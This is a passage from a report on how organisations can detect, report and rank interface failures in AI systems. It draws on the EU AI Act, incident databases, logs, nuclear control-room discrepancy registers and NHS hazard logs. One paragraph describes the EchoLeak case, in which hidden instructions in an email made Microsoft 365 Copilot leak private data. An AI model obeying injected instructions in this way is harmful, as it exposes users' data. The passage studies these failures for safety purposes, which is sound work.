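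But Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. Those rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Until then, it's difficult to say which providers have a duty to report, so Article 73 seems unlikely to have much practical effect. This is consistent with the preamble to the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, which calls for rules reflecting Article 73 to apply to machinery by 2 August 2028, in line with the other high-risk rules.

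Many systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system on the market before December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the preamble, later units of the same type and model are also exempt if at least one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline and the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2029 that its provider first sold in 2027, and the provider might have no duty to report the system's failures.

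Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Orrick adds that the AI Office will also receive reports on AI systems built on a model from the same company, which would include a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model.

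The Commission's stated aims for Article 73 include detecting risks early and ensuring accountability, a combination that Wei and Heim found to be rare. A provider explaining a death to an authority that can penalise it has good reason to report what the law requires, but little reason to speculate about a confusing display. So a company can't rely on Article 73 as its main source of information about interface failures, even once the duty takes full effect.

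### Databases built from press reports

Public databases are the most established channel specific to AI. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to publish. One entry concerns a US Navy experiment in June 2025 that ended early after an unmanned vessel flipped a support boat. The entry, based on a single press report, lists the alleged developers and deployers, the people and craft harmed, the systems involved, the date and the editor. None of this shows whether anyone was watching the vessel on a console or what warnings they had.

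The OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically. An AI model summarises each event, and the monitor labels it an incident if it led to harm or a hazard if it plausibly could. One entry, *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), describes companies that used AI to analyse satellite images and published what they found about US forces. The entry belongs in a database of harms from AI, but anyone counting failures of AI systems would have to exclude it, because the AI may have worked exactly as its users wanted.

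The AI Incident Database has harm taxonomies that classify entries by sector, type of harm and technical cause, among other things. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the database's entries by risk and severity. One of its risk categories is "overreliance and unsafe use". The tracker also records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether the event was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

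Interface failures don't fit this scheme well. If an operator approves a harmful action because the approval prompt left out half of it, labeling the cause "human" or "AI" attributes the failure to the operator or the model, and neither label records the problem with the prompt. The category of overreliance has a similar defect, because it describes what the operator did but not how the screen may have influenced that behavior.

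A finer taxonomy would help only if the underlying reports had more detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. A broad classification could group them together, even though one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Wei and Heim add that the databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Eight of the nine industries they studied had some reporting system besides independent databases.

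These databases are still useful for identifying kinds of failure, but they are a poor basis for deciding what caused any particular one.

### System logs

A log doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to report. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators of an AI agent's failures need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The log should cover every input and output of each component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and version numbers. They would put a redacted log in the incident report and have the developer keep the complete one for investigators.

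They use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, to show what is lost without this information. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. But outsiders still can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as an attack or recognised them and complied anyway, and these two failures need different fixes.

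Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors such as training and the surrounding software, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and "cognitive errors" in which the agent overlooks, misunderstands, misjudges or mishandles something. They adapted this approach from human-factors methods, which classify the errors of pilots and other people. Their version classifies the agent's errors instead and barely covers the human operator.

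The framework would cover much of the OpenClaw case. The compaction that removed Yue's instruction and the short list of stop words are both problems in the surrounding software. But no category covers the missing notice. Among the information that investigators should have, the closest item to a record of her screen is "results returned to users in chatbot interfaces".

Logs of what the program sent the operator are useful but can mislead. A log entry that reads "warning sent" shows only that a signal went out, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. The warning may have appeared in a collapsed panel or below the visible part of the window. To reconstruct what the operator saw, an investigator would also need to know the interface version, what was visible and when, and what the operator clicked or typed. Recording this much detail is close surveillance of employees, so a deployer might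 reasonably limit it to critical tasks.

Developers also delete logs after a set period. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can arrange for the developer to store nothing. If an operator takes more than a month to report a failure, the developer may have no record of it.

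The best arrangement is probably to link a person's report to the log of the same session. OpenAI does something like this when a user includes a conversation ID with a complaint, which lets staff find the matching log. But the ID may also identify the reporter. A company that wants confidential reports would need someone outside the reporter's chain of command to retrieve the log and remove the name, much as NASA does.

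AI laboratories now also publish reports on some of their own incidents. Their investigators can use complete logs, which no journalist has, but each laboratory decides what to disclose. A report useful for studying oversight would record when each alert was raised, when it reached a person, what that person saw and when they responded. With only a timeline of the model's actions, a reader can't tell whether the monitor detected nothing or its alert sat unread for six hours. The remedy would be a better detector in the first case and a better display or more staff in the second.

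### The false report about a Chinese ship

The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), CNN had four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

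Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarizes CNN's account more fully. An analyst for US special operations forces used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as regular intelligence. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce the report.

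The model probably made an error, since the chatbot got the cargo wrong in every account. But in the Hindustan Times version, the AI system combined public information with secret signals intelligence, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it the mixture. If the analyst's selection was misleading, the chatbot may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from bad material. CNN couldn't determine what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst used, so outsiders can't check whether the model was at fault.

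It is not known whether the analyst's screen contributed. It may have displayed the chatbot's guess as a fact, or it may have linked the claim to a document that the analyst never opened. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it is unclear what checks took place and whether the analyst knew of the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's report doesn't show exactly how the analyst used AI. That diagnosis is premature, because nobody has said publicly what the analyst checked or could have checked.

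The evidence is better for the people who received the finished report. They were operators too, since they acted on an AI system's output, and the document was their interface. It apparently looked like any other intelligence report, and they learned of the AI's part in it only when they examined it closely. Several officials handled it the same way, which suggests other competent people would have too. By that test, this was probably an interface failure. A prominent note on the AI's role and the underlying sources might have prompted the closer look much earlier.

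The fault may be older than chatbots, though. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues how uncertain their data is. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

A reader of the public account can identify a probable model error and a probable interface failure in the finished report, but can't tell whether there was also an interface failure at the analyst's desk. The chatbot's answer as the analyst saw it and the report as the officials received it would do much to settle that question. A database entry based on press coverage would have the same gap. Article 73 wouldn't help with a similar case in Europe, because the AI Act excludes military systems and the planned boarding never took place.

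### Missing reports and missing denominators

According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources said that AI errors like the one involving the ship had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The public heard about the ship because the error nearly led to an armed boarding and four people were willing to talk, but less dramatic failures usually go unreported.

Some operators don't report failures because they fear blame, and others because they have found a workaround. Interface failures also go unreported because operators often blame themselves, as Yue did, and people don't usually file complaints about their own mistakes. Operators may also never discover the failure. An operator notices at once when a stop button does nothing, but may never find out that a summary they approved because it looked sound was wrong. Collections of reports therefore overrepresent failed controls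 relative to misleading displays.

Under-reporting varies widely between kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Bird strikes are hard to miss, often leave physical evidence and are rarely the pilot's fault. Few interface failures have any of these features, so operators probably report a much smaller share of them.

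Even if operators reported every failure, the number of reports wouldn't give the failure rate, because a widely used product will get more reports than an obscure one. If a system has N uses, a proportion p of them fail, and operators report a proportion r of the failures, the expected number of reports is N × p × r. To estimate p from the number of reports, an organisation has to know N and r.

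| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 10 |
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports per million sessions | 40 | 200 |
| Share of failures that operators report | 10% | 50% |
| Failures per million sessions | 400 | 400 |

In this invented example, agents A and B fail equally often, but A looks four times worse by the number of reports, and B looks five times worse after accounting for the number of sessions. Likewise, a company that adds a convenient "report a problem" button may receive three times as many reports even if its product hasn't changed. For similar reasons, the FDA warns that its device reports can't be used to establish how often an event occurs or which of two devices is safer.

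N is the easiest of the three to supply because a deployer can count its sessions. Estimating r takes a second, independent search for the same failures. Suppose operators report 30 failures in a month, reviewers of all the month's logs find 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The operators reported 12 of the reviewers' 40, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all failures, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

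The estimate is probably too low, because the failures most obvious to operators are also likely to be the ones reviewers notice. A failure that leaves no trace in the log and that no operator recognises will appear on neither list. Testers still have to plant errors to study such failures, because they then know how many there were to find.

An organisation can act on a fault without knowing how often it occurs. A single credible report is enough to establish that a stop control can fail, and the organisation can then enter the fault in the discrepancy register.

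## The discrepancy register

Like an ordinary bug list, a discrepancy register gives each problem a number, a description and a status. In nuclear practice, each entry also connects the interface flaw to a task that an operator has to do and a mistake that the flaw could cause. The register also keeps the problems that the organisation has decided to accept, and records why.

Under the NRC's 2012 manual, a plant can adapt its existing tracking system to serve as the discrepancy register, and an AI company could likewise add fields to its issue tracker. The plant needs criteria for which problems to record, and it should track each one until the potential for harm to operators' performance has fallen to an acceptable level. Software teams often close a ticket when the new code is merged, which may be well before that point.

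### What an entry contains

The NRC's *Evaluation Criteria for Detailed Control Room Design Reviews*, from the early 1980s, includes a sample report sheet and recommends storing the information in a computer or a punched-card sorter. The reviewer identifies the system and panel, gives the discrepancy a serial number, and notes the number of any photograph. The reviewer then describes the discrepancy and records the operating event and task affected, the safety consequences, and any interaction with other discrepancies. The sheet ends with the proposed correction and its schedule, or a justification for correcting the problem only partly or not at all.

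The sheet has no space for a rank, an owner or proof of closure. The same document has a separate method for ranking, and the 2012 manual covers the other two. Together they give a fairly complete list of fields:

| Field | What it contains | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the interface shows or does, with a serial number and photograph | 1980s sheet |
| Source | How the problem came to light | 1980s advice on record-keeping |
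| Affected task and system | What the operator is doing, and with which equipment | Both documents |
| Possible error | What the operator might get wrong, and what could follow | Both documents |
| Related entries | Other discrepancies that could add to the effect | Both documents |
| Rank | Safety significance | 1980s ranking method |
| Decision | Correct fully, correct partly or leave, with a schedule | 1980s sheet |
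| Reason for leaving it uncorrected | The evidence that the design is acceptable as it is | Both documents |
| Owner | Who logs the problem, tracks it, resolves it and accepts the result | 2012 manual |
| Proof of closure | An account of the resolution that a third party can understand | 2012 manual |

The possible error is probably the easiest field to neglect, because a programmer can often repair a fault without it. A programmer can locate the code from "the status label changes too early", but only the possible error, "the operator walks away believing that the system has stopped", shows what is at stake.

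A decision to leave a problem uncorrected also needs an adequate basis. The NRC's examples include recent research, current practice, trade-off studies and engineering evaluations. "The operators are used to it" is a much weaker reason, since people can get used to a meter that reads 120 when the system is at 480 volts. In the 1980s, plants had to send the NRC a summary justification for any safety-significant discrepancy they left wholly or partly uncorrected, and NRC staff could audit their reasons. A company that keeps a register only for itself has no regulator to check its reasons, so it might ask someone outside the product team to review these entries. It could also adopt the NRC's recommendation that review team members be free to document dissenting opinions.

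### Extra fields for an AI system

An AI system may have changed by the time anyone investigates an incident, so its discrepancy register needs to record more about the moment of failure than a control room's does. The five fields below are a proposal, but some have precedents. The nuclear sheet has a field for a photograph number, and Ezell and colleagues want incident logs to include outputs and version numbers.

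- **Model and prompt version.** The entry needs the same version details as a validation report.
- **The exact screen shown.** A screenshot taken later on a developer's large monitor may not show the problem.
- **The AI's output.** The register should store this separately from the screenshot. If the output was right and the screen misrepresented it, the display is at fault.
- **The operator's time to decide.** This is the time between the appearance of the information and the operator's response.
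- **Whether the event can be reproduced.** A count, such as "3 of 20 runs", is more useful than yes or no.

An operator's time to decide is easy to misread. An approval after four seconds might come from an expert dealing with a simple case or from someone who has stopped reading. A long interval may only mean that the operator was interrupted. The figure is most useful when compared with how long the necessary reading takes, since nobody can check 40 medication changes in four seconds. Managers who use it to judge staff may discourage them from making reports.

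A tester can try to reproduce an event by replaying the saved output through the same version of the interface, to see whether the misleading screen appears again, or by rerunning the model to see whether it repeats the output. Replaying should work nearly every time, even if the model never produces the same output again. Rerunning is much less certain. If the model doesn't repeat the output in 20 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. "Could not reproduce" is therefore a poor reason to close an entry about a model error, and an even worse reason to close one about an interface failure if nobody has tried replaying the saved output.

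Screenshots from a hospital or bank will contain private information. The nuclear sheet holds only the photograph's number, and an AI register can similarly hold a reference to an image in a restricted store.

### Four entries from a pharmacist's console

Consider a hypothetical hospital where an AI proposes changes to medication orders, such as a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys. A pharmacist approves the proposals in batches on a console, and the software then writes the changes into patients' records one at a time. A Stop button is supposed to halt this. The register has four open entries, each with a screenshot and version numbers on file:

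| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Narrow screens cut off dose units: "5 mL" appears as "5 m" | The same green mark means "high confidence" and "no data" | The display says "stopped" while the current batch is still running | Two panes use different date formats |
| Source | Pharmacist using a ward laptop | Expert review | Pharmacist's report | Same report as D3 |
| Task | Checking a dose | Choosing which proposals to examine closely | Halting unwanted changes | Checking the age of a blood test |
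| System | Proposal list | Proposal list | Batch control | Proposal and patient-record panes |
| Possible error | Approves millilitres as milligrams | Assumes the AI has checked kidney function | Leaves while wrong changes are still reaching records | Takes an old result for a recent one |
| AI's output | Correct, with the full unit | "No kidney result found" | Wrong doses, logged separately as a model error | Correct date |
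| Time to decide | 6 seconds | None, found at a desk | 11 seconds before pressing Stop | Not recorded |
| Reproducible | Always in a narrow window | Whenever data are missing | Whenever a batch is running | Always, but only some dates are ambiguous |
| Owner | Console developer | Console developer | Batch-software developer | Console developer |
| Rank and decision | Pending | Pending | Pending | Pending |

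A pharmacist's knowledge gives some protection against D1, because the wrong unit often makes a dose absurd. But with a morphine solution that contains 10 mg in 5 mL, 5 mg and 5 mL are both believable doses, and the second contains twice as much morphine.

A tester could easily miss D4. If one pane puts the day first and the other the month, "03/04" may mean 3 April or 4 March, but "25/04" can only mean 25 April. Dates are ambiguous on the 132 days a year when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. Somebody who tests the console with results from late April may notice the inconsistency and dismiss it as cosmetic.

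The AI's output was correct in D1 and D4, and in D2 the AI correctly reported that it had found nothing. A list of model errors would therefore omit all three.

### From report to closure

D3 began as an untidy complaint from a pharmacist. She wrote that the AI was cutting doses for patients with healthy kidneys, and that more changes went through after she pressed Stop and saw "stopped". She also wrote that she had trouble working out which results the AI had used because the dates didn't match.

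The person who keeps the register has to split this complaint up. The wrong doses are a model error and belong with the model's faults. The false "stopped" becomes D3, and the dates become D4. A workable rule is to open one entry for each problem that somebody could fix and check separately. Otherwise a developer might fix the dates and mark the whole complaint as resolved. Each entry should still point to the original report, since it matters that one pharmacist encountered all three problems within a few minutes.

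A colleague reviewing the logs then finds seven orders that changed after a stop command, and a second pharmacist complains that Stop "doesn't work". The log finding describes the same fault as D3, so the keeper merges the two. The keeper retains both accounts because the log shows how many changes went through, but only the first pharmacist can explain what she believed at the time. Someone needs to phone the second pharmacist before merging her complaint. If her screen never said "stopped", her command may not have reached the software, which would be a different fault with a different repair.

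When two entries are related but need different repairs, the keeper should link them and leave both open. Linking helps because, according to the NRC, a team that can retrieve every discrepancy on a piece of equipment can plan the corrections together.

The next step is to fill in the analysis. For D3, the keeper might ask a pharmacist what she would do after seeing "stopped". She might turn to another patient, or start correcting the wrong orders by hand while the software is still changing them. The developers could easily miss the second possibility, and it makes the entry more serious. Then the organisation ranks D3 and decides what to do about it.

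Under the 2012 manual, the plant should specify who logs, tracks and resolves a problem, and who accepts the outcome. In the hospital, a medication-safety pharmacist could log and track the problem, the developer could resolve it, and the chief pharmacist could accept the outcome. It would be unwise to let the developer accept the repair as well.

The proof of closure for D3 can't just be "fixed in version 4.3", because a third party couldn't tell from this how the developer resolved the problem. A better record would state that the display now shows "stopping" with the number of changes still to come, that it shows "stopped" only after the last change, and who checked this and how. The entry stays in the register so that someone can find D3 and repeat the check if a later update changes how batches run.

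### Minor discrepancies that add up

Nuclear reviewers have to consider the cumulative effect of discrepancies on an operator's performance as well as each discrepancy on its own, whereas a bug list encourages people to judge each item separately. The NRC's example is a display with numerals slightly smaller than the recommended size. This may not matter in a well-lit, well-organised control room, but operators may have real difficulty reading the display if it is also in a dark corner or above the recommended viewing height.

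Under the 1980s method, reviewers re-examine both the discrepancies they considered insignificant and the low-consequence ones they don't plan to correct. If a combination of these could cause an error or unsafe operation, reviewers raise the priority of each discrepancy in it. The 2012 manual adds that reviewers should consider the combined effect when one plant system has discrepancies spread across several displays.

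D2 and D4 show why this is worth doing. Suppose the console displays the green mark on 1,000 proposals for which the AI found no recent kidney result, and in 100 of these cases the pharmacist assumes the AI has checked. She normally also looks at the date of the latest blood test, which alerts her to the problem in 90 of the 100 cases, so 10 bad approvals get through. If the mismatched date formats make this check fail in 30 of those 90 cases, 40 bad approvals get through.

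These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. A reviewer who assesses D2 alone might tolerate it, expecting pharmacists to check the dates, and one who assesses D4 alone might tolerate it, expecting the AI's mark to warn pharmacists about missing results. But each discrepancy weakens the safeguard that makes the other look tolerable.

Comparing every entry with every other soon becomes impractical, since a register with 200 entries contains 19,900 pairs. If the entries are spread evenly over 20 tasks, comparing only those that affect the same task reduces this to 900 pairs, or 45 per task. This reduction is the main practical reason to record the affected task carefully. Sorting by system as well will catch some of the combinations across tasks.

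Accepted discrepancies have to stay in this comparison. Many software teams mark such items "won't fix" and never look at them again, so a new problem that makes an old one dangerous may go unnoticed. But almost any two flaws could combine in some imaginable situation, so before reviewers raise a combination's priority, they should have to write down a specific sequence through which it leads to an error on a real task, as with D2 and D4.

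### Clusters and the design process

Several discrepancies of the same kind may have a common cause. The NRC wants plants to consider whether discrepancies point to a broader problem. If many involve the remote shutdown panel, for instance, its designers may have applied the style guide inconsistently. Several wrong labels may call for a fuller check of the labelling.

In both D2 and D3, the pharmacist's console presents something as known when it isn't. The green mark in D2 appears without any data behind it, and "stopped" in D3 appears when someone presses the button, whether or not the batch has stopped. The Three Mile Island valve light had the same defect as D3. A developer who notices the pattern would check every status indicator on the console for these two faults and would probably find more cases. The permanent remedy is a design rule that an indicator must show the measured state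 and must look different when that state is unknown.

D1 and D4 suggest a different weakness. Perhaps nobody tested the console on a ward laptop, or two teams built the panes without a common standard for displaying values. The developer can find out from the test plan and the style guide.

A cluster can also appear because people examined one part of the interface more closely than others. If an expert spent a whole day on the proposal list and ten minutes on the batch controls, the register will contain more entries about the proposal list even if the batch controls are worse. The source field helps here, because four similar entries from separate sources are better evidence of a common cause than four from one reviewer. Even a doubtful cluster may justify spending an hour looking for more examples, but not redesigning the console.

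### Hazard logs in England's health service

The closest established equivalent for software is the hazard log that England's National Health Service (NHS) expects for health IT. Standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from an NHS trust in the north of England, describes the log as a structured list of scenarios that could harm someone. The log records each hazard's causes, impacts and controls, along with the estimated risk under the usual safeguards and after additional controls. A clinical safety officer writes the log, and the trust maintains it until the product is retired.

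The trust holds a workshop with clinicians, IT staff, the manufacturer, and patients or carers to find hazards. They break the work into tasks and use a list of prompts to ask what could go wrong in each one. Before the system goes live, staff trace each control to evidence that it exists, such as a test script, a configuration decision or training material.

This process covers interface failures. One of the screening questions in TEWV's procedure is whether information could mislead a clinician "if incorrect". For D1 the answer might be no, because the AI's dose is correct. But another is whether failing to present some information could affect care, and the missing unit clearly could. If the answer to either question is yes, the product needs a clinical safety case, the documented argument that it is safe to use.

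A hazard log lists possible harms and their causes, whereas a discrepancy register lists the flaws themselves. The hospital's log might have a single hazard, "patient receives the wrong dose after a pharmacist's approval", with D1, D2 and D4 among its causes. Grouping discrepancies that could lead to the same injury helps staff assess their cumulative effects, but a small flaw may never enter the log if nobody can yet connect it to a harm. A hospital could keep both records and link each discrepancy to the hazard it contributes to. Staff could then enter D4 in the register on the day they noticed it, and add it to the hazard log once they had worked out how it could hurt a patient.

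The NHS also divides the work usefully between developer and deployer. TEWV asks the supplier for its hazard log as early as possible after signing the contract, and uses it to prepare its own. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a standard for suppliers whose current version took effect in July 2026, requires a log that shows each hazard's history from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. An AI developer and its customers could divide the work in much the same way, since the developer knows the product's faults and a customer such as a hospital knows how its staff use the product, including whether its pharmacists work on laptops with narrow screens.

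Health and care bodies' current legal duty is only to "have regard to" the two standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 made it possible to require compliance, including from IT suppliers, and future revisions will probably do so. NHS England also acknowledges in the review that the current standards, last updated in 2018, don't adequately cover the risks of AI. A consultation on changing them was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

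Compliance is another problem. Participants in 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 consistently considered existing enforcement insufficient. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports on a 2026 study in which Roy-Highley and colleagues looked for the causes of low compliance. The English system is therefore good evidence that software organisations can keep such logs, but not that most of them do.

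### Whether AI developers publish registers

Some hazard logs are public. The *UK Core Hazard Log* is meant to record hazards, measures to reduce them, supporting evidence and the status of actions, and a clinical safety officer has to approve each version. But it covers a British standard for exchanging health data between computer systems, which is very different from an AI product used by a human operator.

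It is unclear whether any AI developer publishes a comparable register of interface discrepancies. The public records of the OpenClaw and Cursor cases don't amount to one. Release notes mainly list what developers have changed, while a register would also have to list the discrepancies they know about and have decided not to fix.

Developers have understandable reasons to keep that part private. A list of unrepaired faults could help attackers, and lawyers could use it after an accident. Those objections are much weaker for customers who have to supervise the system. NHS trusts already ask suppliers for their hazard logs. A hospital considering the pharmacist's console could likewise ask for the relevant entries under a confidentiality agreement, and so learn about D3 before one of its pharmacists relied on the word "stopped".

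## Ranking discrepancies by consequence

A review of a large interface can produce hundreds of discrepancies, too many to repair at once. Nuclear plants order repairs mainly by how much harm could follow if a discrepancy led an operator into an error, and less by how likely the error is. AI developers and deployers would have to adopt this practice from the nuclear industry. It would rank the hospital's four entries, D1 to D4, differently from how a usability specialist probably would.

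### The NRC's method from the 1980s

When plants reviewed their control rooms after Three Mile Island, the NRC judged their ranking methods on four points. A plant needed to assess how far each discrepancy degraded operators' performance, how it affected plant safety, and how it might interact with other discrepancies. The plant also needed to set appropriate priorities for repair, with a high priority for any discrepancy that had already led to an error.

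A discrepancy was significant if an event report, an interview or some other record linked it to a crew's error. For other discrepancies, the NRC suggested that reviewers rate how strongly they agreed with 23 statements. Some concern the operator, such as whether the discrepancy causes confusion or delays feedback. Others concern the task, such as whether it is stressful or belongs to an emergency procedure. Another is that operators have tried to correct the discrepancy themselves, for example with temporary labels. This is useful to check because a handwritten note taped to a panel is evidence of trouble that nobody reported. In the hospital, the equivalent might be a pharmacist who tells new colleagues to wait a minute after pressing Stop.

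Reviewers then consider what an error could lead to. Consequences are high if the error could make operation unsafe or break one of the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence. The answers place each discrepancy in one of four categories:

| Category | Chance of error | Consequences | Suggested timing of equipment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | First refuelling outage after the plant's report |
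| II | Low | High | Second refuelling outage |
| III | High or low | Low | Plant's choice |
| IV | Not significant | Not significant | Plant's choice |

The plant should therefore decide whether to repair a discrepancy based on the consequences of an error, and how soon based mostly on the chance of one. Repairing a discrepancy that causes frequent errors with minor consequences can wait indefinitely, unless it combines with others to cause something worse. Repairs that need only paint, tape or a new label shouldn't wait for an outage.

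The NRC's wording is inconsistent about how to rank discrepancies linked to past errors. One passage reserves category I for discrepancies with high consequences, while another puts every discrepancy from operating experience in that category. Under the second reading, a meter that once caused a trivial slip would outrank a faulty emergency control that nobody had yet needed. The first reading fits the rest of the method better.

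Reviewers should also consider whether someone would notice the error in time to correct it. The NRC mentions studies in which errors were less likely, and early recovery more likely, when more than one person took part in a decision. A person supervising an AI agent alone lacks this protection, so the same flaw may deserve a higher rank in that setting than in a control room with a full crew.

### The three tiers of the 2012 manual

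The NRC's 2012 manual no longer separates likely errors from unlikely ones. It asks the plant to consider which tasks and systems a discrepancy affects, including their part in possible accidents, and then sets out three tiers:

- A discrepancy has direct safety consequences if it could impair people's performance enough to reduce the plant's safety margin below an acceptable level. The NRC expects the plant to correct it.
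- A discrepancy with a potential but less severe effect on safety also needs correcting, unless the plant can justify leaving it alone.
- The plant should correct discrepancies that could affect its performance, the working of its equipment or the efficiency of its staff. Examples include missing information in tasks that matter for producing electricity or protecting the owner's investment.

The third tier has no exception of its own, but a plant can still leave a third-tier discrepancy uncorrected if it has an adequate basis for doing so.

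Two signs that a discrepancy belongs in the top tier are a breach of the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating limits, and a failure on a pass/fail measure in the validation test. An AI deployer has no technical specifications, but it can set pass/fail measures. If a hospital decides before testing that no order may change after the console displays "stopped", one such change puts the discrepancy in the top tier without any debate about its severity.

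### A turbine control upgrade

*Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes how such a ranking worked at a US nuclear plant that was replacing its analogue turbine controls with a digital system. Idaho National Laboratory published the results. Because the turbine controls aren't a safety system, the plant didn't have to carry out the NRC's full validation process and used a reduced version.

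One crew of two supervisors and two reactor operators, all trained on the new system, worked through 11 scenarios in a simulator over about two days. Two specialists from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology led the validation and made the final decisions. They had taken no part in the earlier design and testing. Utility and laboratory staff and a consultant advised them.

Observers rated how well the crew achieved specific goals on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 meant "probably not acceptable" and 4 meant "probably acceptable". After each scenario, the operators rated their own workload and situation awareness and discussed any difficulties in an interview. The team recorded a potential discrepancy if:

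- a high-priority goal scored 2 or lower
- the high-priority goals averaged 3 or lower
- an operator's rating fell in the worst quarter of the workload or awareness scale
- the expert observers agreed, at least by majority, that something from an interview or their own notes was a problem

The team then merged related problems, checked whether different measures supported the same conclusion, and assigned priorities. Braarud and colleagues give no totals, so the numbers below are counts of the items in their lists.

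| Priority | Possible consequences | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, indirect or potential effects on safety or plant availability | 0 | None |
| 2 | Potential effects on the performance of the plant or its staff | 30 | A greyed-out button for stopping the turbine; a trackpad that made it easy to send a command by accident |
| 3 | Anything else | 6 | A pop-up menu that covered other information; a valve shown at 1% when set to 0% |

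The 30 priority 2 entries describe 28 different problems, because two problems appear twice. Only seven entries are under the interface heading. Eleven are about procedures, seven are about the operators' proficiency, and five are about the simulator.

The team found no priority 1 discrepancies, so it saw no human-factors reason to halt the upgrade. The upgrade would be acceptable if the plant dealt satisfactorily with the priority 2 discrepancies, and the priority 3 items could wait for future modifications. A priority 1 discrepancy that the plant couldn't resolve would have made the design unacceptable.

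Finding no priority 1 discrepancies is weaker evidence than it sounds. A problem that would trouble one crew in ten has only a 10% chance of troubling the single crew in the test. The simulator also couldn't reproduce some malfunctions, so the team relied mainly on interviews and observations. Their top priority was broader than the NRC's top tier, though, because it included potential safety effects and plant availability, so it was less likely to be empty. But the operators' tasks didn't directly affect any safety system, so a serious safety problem would have been surprising anyway.

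Some of the rankings are debatable. Braarud and colleagues call the greyed-out button "particularly important" and want it available at all times. If operators can't use it to stop the turbine, that seems at least a potential threat to plant availability, which would make the discrepancy priority 1. The operators may have had another dependable way to stop the turbine, but the list doesn't give a reason for the rank. A discrepancy register should include the reason for each rank so somebody can challenge the rank later.

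In another priority 2 entry, a bar graph labeled "Bypass Valve Position" actually showed the total demand on the valves, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed the signal sent to the valve. The suggested repair was to relabel the graph. The same mistake on a reactor's relief valve would presumably rank much higher, because the consequences depend on the equipment as well as the flaw.

The classification by cause is also doubtful in places. One icon showed a valve as closed when it was 2% open, and the team listed this under operator proficiency. Most competent operators would probably believe the icon, which suggests an interface failure. The rank might be the same either way, but a plant that accepts the team's classification will retrain its operators without correcting the icon.

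### Severity first in medical devices

The FDA reached a similar position for medical devices. Its 2016 guidance on human factors defines a task as critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, would or could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. The definition doesn't depend on how likely the mistake is.

The FDA acknowledges that risk normally combines the probability of harm with its severity, but it puts severity first for use errors because their probability is "very difficult to determine" and because many cannot be anticipated until people try the device. The first reason is more convincing. An unanticipated error has no severity rating either, so the second reason is a better argument for testing than for ranking by severity.

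The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, reports that the new edition adds definitions of terms such as "serious harm" but keeps the overall process. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the guidance still focuses on critical tasks.

### Nielsen's scale and disagreement between raters

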